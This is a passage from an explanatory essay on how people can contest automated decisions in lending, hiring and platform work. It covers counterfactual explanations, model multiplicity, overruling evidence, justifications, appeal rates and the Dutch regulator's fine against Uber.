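| Ana | 90% | 70% | Yes | Is wrong in both senses |
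| Beth | 90% | 70% | No | Is normatively correct, but her data don't support it |
| Carla | 60% | 60% | Yes | Is normatively wrong, but her data support it |

"Correct" here means correct by the bank's own standards, which may themselves be unfair. Freiesleben and colleagues chose this meaning because few disputes reach a court, and in a negotiation the bank will find it hard to reject its own principles.

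They then rank what an applicant might be able to show:

| Level | What she can show |
|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision is wrong about her |
| Epistemic contestability | Her true data don't support the decision |
| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision for some file close to hers |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for some file close to hers |

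The levels are ranked by how good a reason each gives for reversing the decision. If the data in her file are right, each of the lower three levels implies the ones below it. The top level does not imply the next one, as Carla's case shows.

### An error somewhere nearby

People often judge explanations by rules of thumb, such as that similar applicants should get the same decision. In a standard set of 1,000 German credit records, Freiesleben and colleagues found that a decision tree refused one applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved a loan of 1,382. LIME also gave the requested amount a positive weight, suggesting that asking for more money made the applicant a better risk. Most people would conclude that the refusal was a mistake. The model was deliberately crude, and its accuracy was 68 per cent, whereas approving everyone would have been 70 per cent accurate.

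Even when the rule of thumb is sound, such a conflict shows only that there is an error somewhere near the applicant's file. One of their counterexamples uses a bank that knows a single number $x$ about each applicant, which we can think of as a savings index from 0 to 1. The index equals the person's true chance of repaying, and the bank should lend above 0.5. Its faulty model estimates the chance as

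$$\hat p(x)=\begin{cases}2x & \text{if } x<0.5\\ 2-2x & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

It therefore approves people between 0.25 and 0.75 and refuses everyone else. Their applicant is in the position of Dana below. Ella, at the other end of the scale, gets the same estimate from the same model:

| | Dana | Dana's counterfactual | Ella | Ella's counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings index | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
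| True chance of repaying | 20% | 26% | 80% | 74% |
| Model's estimate | 40% | 52% | 40% | 52% |
| Model's decision | Refuse | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
| Right decision | Refuse | Refuse | Approve | Approve |

Both women learn that a change of 0.06 in their index would have got them the loan. Both can object that such similar people should get the same decision, and both have found a real error. But the bank was right to refuse Dana and would be wrong to approve people at 0.26, whereas it was wrong to refuse Ella. Ella might notice that she would need a lower index to get the loan, which is odd, but this only proves that the model's decision is wrong either for her or for people at 0.74.

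LIME can reveal even less. For someone with an index of 0.60, it would report that a higher index lowers the estimated chance of repaying, although the true chance rises. The model's estimates near 0.60 are therefore wrong, yet it correctly approves everyone between 0.50 and 0.70.

The third method they examine, Anchors, looks for conditions sufficient to determine the model's decision. In the German data, a simpler tree refused all 83 applicants who met two conditions about their bank account and the length of the loan. Ten of them also met conditions that, under an assumed rule of thumb, should have been enough for approval. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that such a conflict, too, shows only that some nearby decision is mistaken. That conclusion holds only for applicants whom the rule of thumb doesn't cover. If a sound rule covers the applicant, her refusal must be wrong, though she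 could then cite the rule without using Anchors.

Most models make some mistakes, so a lender could fairly reply that an error in a similar case proves little about this applicant. The error may still be a good enough reason for someone to look at her file again.

### Three kinds of evidence for reversing a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that should carry more weight. One is predictive multiplicity. Suppose a bank trains 100 models that perform about equally well and differ only in arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers at the start of training. If 60 refuse an applicant and 40 approve her, at least 40 of them are wrong about her, whatever the right answer is. In general, assuming that her data are correct,

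$$P(\hat d\neq d)\;\ge\;\min\{P(\hat d=1),\,P(\hat d=0)\}$$

where $\hat d$ is the decision of a randomly drawn model and $d$ is the decision her data support.

This is a weaker argument for reversal than it seems. If refusing her is right, the 40 models that approve her are wrong, and 40 per cent is the chance that a model drawn at random would make that mistake. The split does show that her refusal depended partly on luck, which is a reasonable complaint if the bank has no reason to prefer its own model. But some people will be close to any threshold, and a bank that approved everyone on whom its models disagreed would in effect be lowering the threshold.

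Agreement among the models doesn't prove much either, because all 100 could have learned the same mistake from their shared data. For example, models trained to predict healthcare costs would all underestimate the needs of patients who get less care.

A more straightforward reason to contest a decision is that the data about the person are wrong. The British lender approves people who earn £25,000 if they have a five-year credit history but refuses them if they have a two-year one. Suppose a man with that income has a five-year history, but his file shows two years because a credit bureau lost track of an older account when he changed his name. If he proves this, the lender has to approve him or doubt its own model.

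A person who wants to contest a decision based on wrong data needs to see their file and find out what the model would do with the right data. Freiesleben and colleagues call the second of these what-if access. Glenn Rodríguez did not have it when he found the mistake in his COMPAS score.

The remaining kind is overruling evidence, which concerns facts the model doesn't take into account. A student flagged for cheating by software can show her drafts, handwritten notes and the document's version history. The applicant who repaid loans abroad could send in her foreign records. Suppose 60 per cent of people with her British file repay, but the figure rises to 95 per cent among those who also have such records. If the lender requires at least an 80 per cent chance of repayment, it is right to refuse her on the British file alone but should approve her once it sees the foreign records.

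Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a proof that using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, provided the models make the best use of it. The proof works for a threshold of 50 per cent but not in general. Suppose a lender requires an 80 per cent chance of repayment, and 162 of 200 applicants (81 per cent) would repay. The lender approves them all and is wrong about 38. New evidence then splits the applicants into two groups of 100, with 87 who would repay in one and 75 in the other. The lender now refuses the second group and is wrong about 88 people, because 13 of those it approves default and 75 of those it refuses would have repaid.

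The lender is still better off. Its threshold of 80 per cent means that it considers a default four times as bad as a lost customer, and with that weighting its total cost falls from 152 to 127. But extra evidence about everyone can hurt applicants. The risk is smaller in an appeal, because applicants choose what to send. Lenders will be cautious about evidence chosen this way, and since their model can't process it, the applicant has to explain why it should change the decision.

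These proposals would be expensive because lenders would have to train several models, reveal something about how they work, and answer everyone who sends in new facts. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that an institution that can't support challenges perhaps shouldn't automate the decision. They also argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to much of this evidence, because it gives them the right to express their point of view and contest some automated decisions.

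### Letting people question the model

Huang and Grote reach a similar conclusion by working through cases. Suppose Kenji was turned down for a job he would have got with one more year of experience, and would also have got if he were white. A method that looks for the smallest change might report only the year of experience. They argue that he should also be able to rely on the counterfactual about race, even though it isn't the smallest change.

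Testing one trait at a time is not enough, because a model might reject a woman who isn't white and accept her only if both her race and her sex were different. With five such traits, there are 31 combinations to check.

A counterfactual about race shows a problem with the decision about Kenji himself, not just an error in a nearby case. This is consistent with the work of Freiesleben and colleagues, who deliberately set moral objections aside and consider only whether the decision-maker's beliefs are right.

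Other people need facts that no counterfactual contains. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, applied for low-skilled service jobs with employers that used personality tests. He could have learned from a counterfactual that a better test result would have got him an interview. He would still have had to show that his illness lowered the result and that it didn't affect his work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support this, but another applicant with the same counterfactual might not have any.

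In an invented example, a model predicts that a vegan called Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and that he wouldn't be if he ate meat. Vegan diets often contain less iron, so the prediction sounds reasonable. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron. Even if the model is right about 95 per cent of people, he has good reason to think he is among the other 5 per cent. To argue this, he has to know how diet, iron and fatigue are connected.

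Counterfactuals are also an inefficient way to find clerical errors, and showing people their records would be simpler. Suppose a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has recorded her debts wrongly. A counterfactual will reveal the error only if it happens to include debt and gives a limit that she knows she already meets.

Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people ask the model their own questions. Behm could have asked what the model would have decided with a better test result, and then with a different race. This makes it harder for the institution to choose only explanations that suit it. The number of questions has to be limited, because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. Huang and Grote suggest that case workers could help people use their questions well, as a doctor's questions help a patient work out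 which habits might be causing her headaches.

The proposal is promising but untested. Someone limited to ten questions can't check all 31 combinations, and case workers cost money. An institution could also answer questions using a fairer model than the one that made the decision, just as it could mislead an auditor who submits test cases. A regulator would have to check that the answers match past decisions.

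### Justifying the decision instead

Another proposal is to give people reasons why a decision was right, whether or not those reasons produced it. This is also called justification, though Huang and Grote use that word to mean the argument for using a model at all.

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. They think post-hoc explanations are supposed to provide motivating reasons but fail to, whereas people can give normative reasons even for the decisions of an opaque model. They compare this to an appeal court, which examines the reasons in a judge's written opinion without trying to find out what she was actually thinking.

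Suppose an algorithm puts a patient called Tom at number 57 of 100 in the queue for a kidney. A justification would compare how much each patient needs the organ and how likely the transplant is to succeed. If the first 50 places all went to older white patients in poor health and the other 50 to young black patients in good health, including Tom, the order would be hard to defend. If the hospital claimed that it had drawn lots, which might count as a fair procedure, anyone who saw the whole queue could reject the claim, because a fair draw would put all the white patients first only about once in $10^{29}$ attempts.

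Górski makes a similar proposal for credit scoring. A lender would set out the facts, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument connecting them to the decision, because a customer who wants to contest a refusal needs arguments she can answer. Henin and Le Métayer built Algocate, a tool that produces evidence for and against a decision. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, the tool is hard to use in practice because somebody first has to write all the norms in logical form and rank the arguments by strength.

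A justification can mislead people at least as easily as a surrogate model. Someone with access to the original model can run it to check whether the surrogate describes it accurately, but a justification can be sound even if the reasons it gives played no part in the decision. Zhou and Joachims could justify most decisions even when the system sorted people by race.

Babic and colleagues describe an otherwise fair algorithm for allocating organs that reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. They use the example to show that understanding an algorithm doesn't always lead to trust. But patients could object to the car rule only because they knew about it. A justification based on medical need might be convincing for nearly every patient and never mention cars.

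The comparison with appeal courts has the same weakness. Babic and colleagues accept that evidence of a bribe would matter to an appeal court, so what produced a decision is sometimes relevant. It is surely relevant when the decision was produced by racial discrimination.

They also acknowledge that people can invent false justifications or offer justifications only to placate those affected, and they are sceptical about automating justification. Górski thinks language models could produce "seemingly convincing" justifications and is working on adding logical rules to make them more reliable. An applicant would still need some way to check the justifications.

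Justifications are still useful because they expose an institution's standards to criticism. A lender that has to defend its rule about British credit histories may be unable to explain why foreign ones don't count. People would be best protected if they got both a justification and a faithful explanation.

### Who has to find the mistake

When an institution has to justify using a model, its own experts must show that the model is reliable. When a person contests a decision, she has to find the mistake herself. Better evidence helps only those who appeal, and a successful appeal has several steps:

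$$\text{mistakes corrected}=\text{share who appeal}\times\text{share who find the evidence}\times\text{share whom the reviewer believes}$$

Suppose one in five people who are wrongly refused appeals, half of them find the evidence they need, and the reviewer believes 80 per cent of those who do. Only 8 per cent of wrong refusals would be corrected. If everyone who appealed found the evidence, the figure would still be only 16 per cent. In the Dublin study, explanations reduced people's intention to appeal, so they may also reduce the number of appeals.

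People who work long hours, speak the language poorly or can't afford advice are probably less likely to appeal. Suppose two groups each have 100 wrong refusals, and 30 people appeal in the first group but only 10 in the second. A reviewer who accepts 80 per cent of appeals will correct 24 mistakes in the first group and 8 in the second. Appeals could then widen a gap between groups even though the reviewer treats everyone alike.

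### The Uber drivers' dispute

A dispute between Uber and its drivers in France shows how hard it can be to challenge an automated decision. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems automatically suspended some drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and the drivers lost their Uber income while suspended. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for making fully automated decisions unlawfully and telling drivers too little about them, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has stopped the violations and appealed against the fine.

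The authority says computers permanently removed some drivers with low ratings. According to Euronext, Uber says it never automated permanent removals and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. Uber's systems looked for signs of fraud such as unnecessary detours that increased the fare. A driver who took a longer route because of a closed road would have had good overruling evidence, but no chance to present it before he lost work.

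The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human should have reviewed the decisions first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The timing matters because drivers lose income while they appeal. Suppose a company suspends 1,000 drivers who each earn €100 a day, and 50 of the suspensions are mistaken. Even if all 50 drivers appeal and win after five days, they lose €25,000 in total. Reviewing every case first would prevent this, but it would take more staff and delay the 950 justified suspensions.

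CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, filed a complaint against Uber with the French regulator in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers and added to it in 2021. The case went to the Dutch authority because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. The fine came six years after the complaint and doesn't compensate the drivers for their lost earnings. Few of them could have pursued such a long case alone.

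The dispute doesn't show how many suspensions were mistaken. Part of the problem was that drivers got too little information, so it also isn't an example of people accepting a decision because a simple explanation reassured them.

Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber says its policies include human reviews. How much a review helps depends on what the reviewer does. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) quotes European guidelines under which human involvement must be "not a token review", so someone who simply approves every score doesn't meet that standard. Britain has allowed more kinds of significant automated decisions since February 2026, subject to safeguards.

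A reviewer who sees only the model's score and the file it was based on will probably repeat many of the model's mistakes. Reviewers may also put in less effort if the model is usually right, as the recruiters with the more accurate AI apparently did. They are likely to be most useful when they see evidence the model lacked, form their own opinion before seeing the score, and have the authority to overrule the model.

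### Unfairness that individual appeals may miss

Huang and Grote point out that a decision can discriminate against one person even if the model performs similarly across groups, and that a model can harm a group without harming every member. Individual challenges can therefore miss harm to a group. At the British lender, the model approved 40 per cent of applicants born in Britain but 20 per cent of those born abroad. The model doesn't use birthplace, so no refused applicant can show that a different birthplace would have changed her result. Her file may also be accurate, and equally accurate models trained on the same records may all refuse her too.

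She could still send in evidence of loans repaid abroad. Suppose 30 of the 160 refused applicants born abroad have such evidence, and 6 of them appeal and win. The lender would then have approved 46 of the 200 applicants born abroad, or 23 per cent. The other 24 with such evidence would still have no loan, despite equally good records. If the lender accepted foreign records from everyone, it would approve 70, or 35 per cent, and the gap would fall to 5 points without anyone having to appeal.

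Individual appeals can lead to a change like this if somebody reviews them together. The lender could record why each appeal succeeded, and six reversals because of foreign loans would be a good reason to change the rule. The lender may not want to look for such patterns, so a regulator or an association would also need access to the records. The French drivers' complaint led to an investigation of Uber's general practice because an association had brought their cases together.
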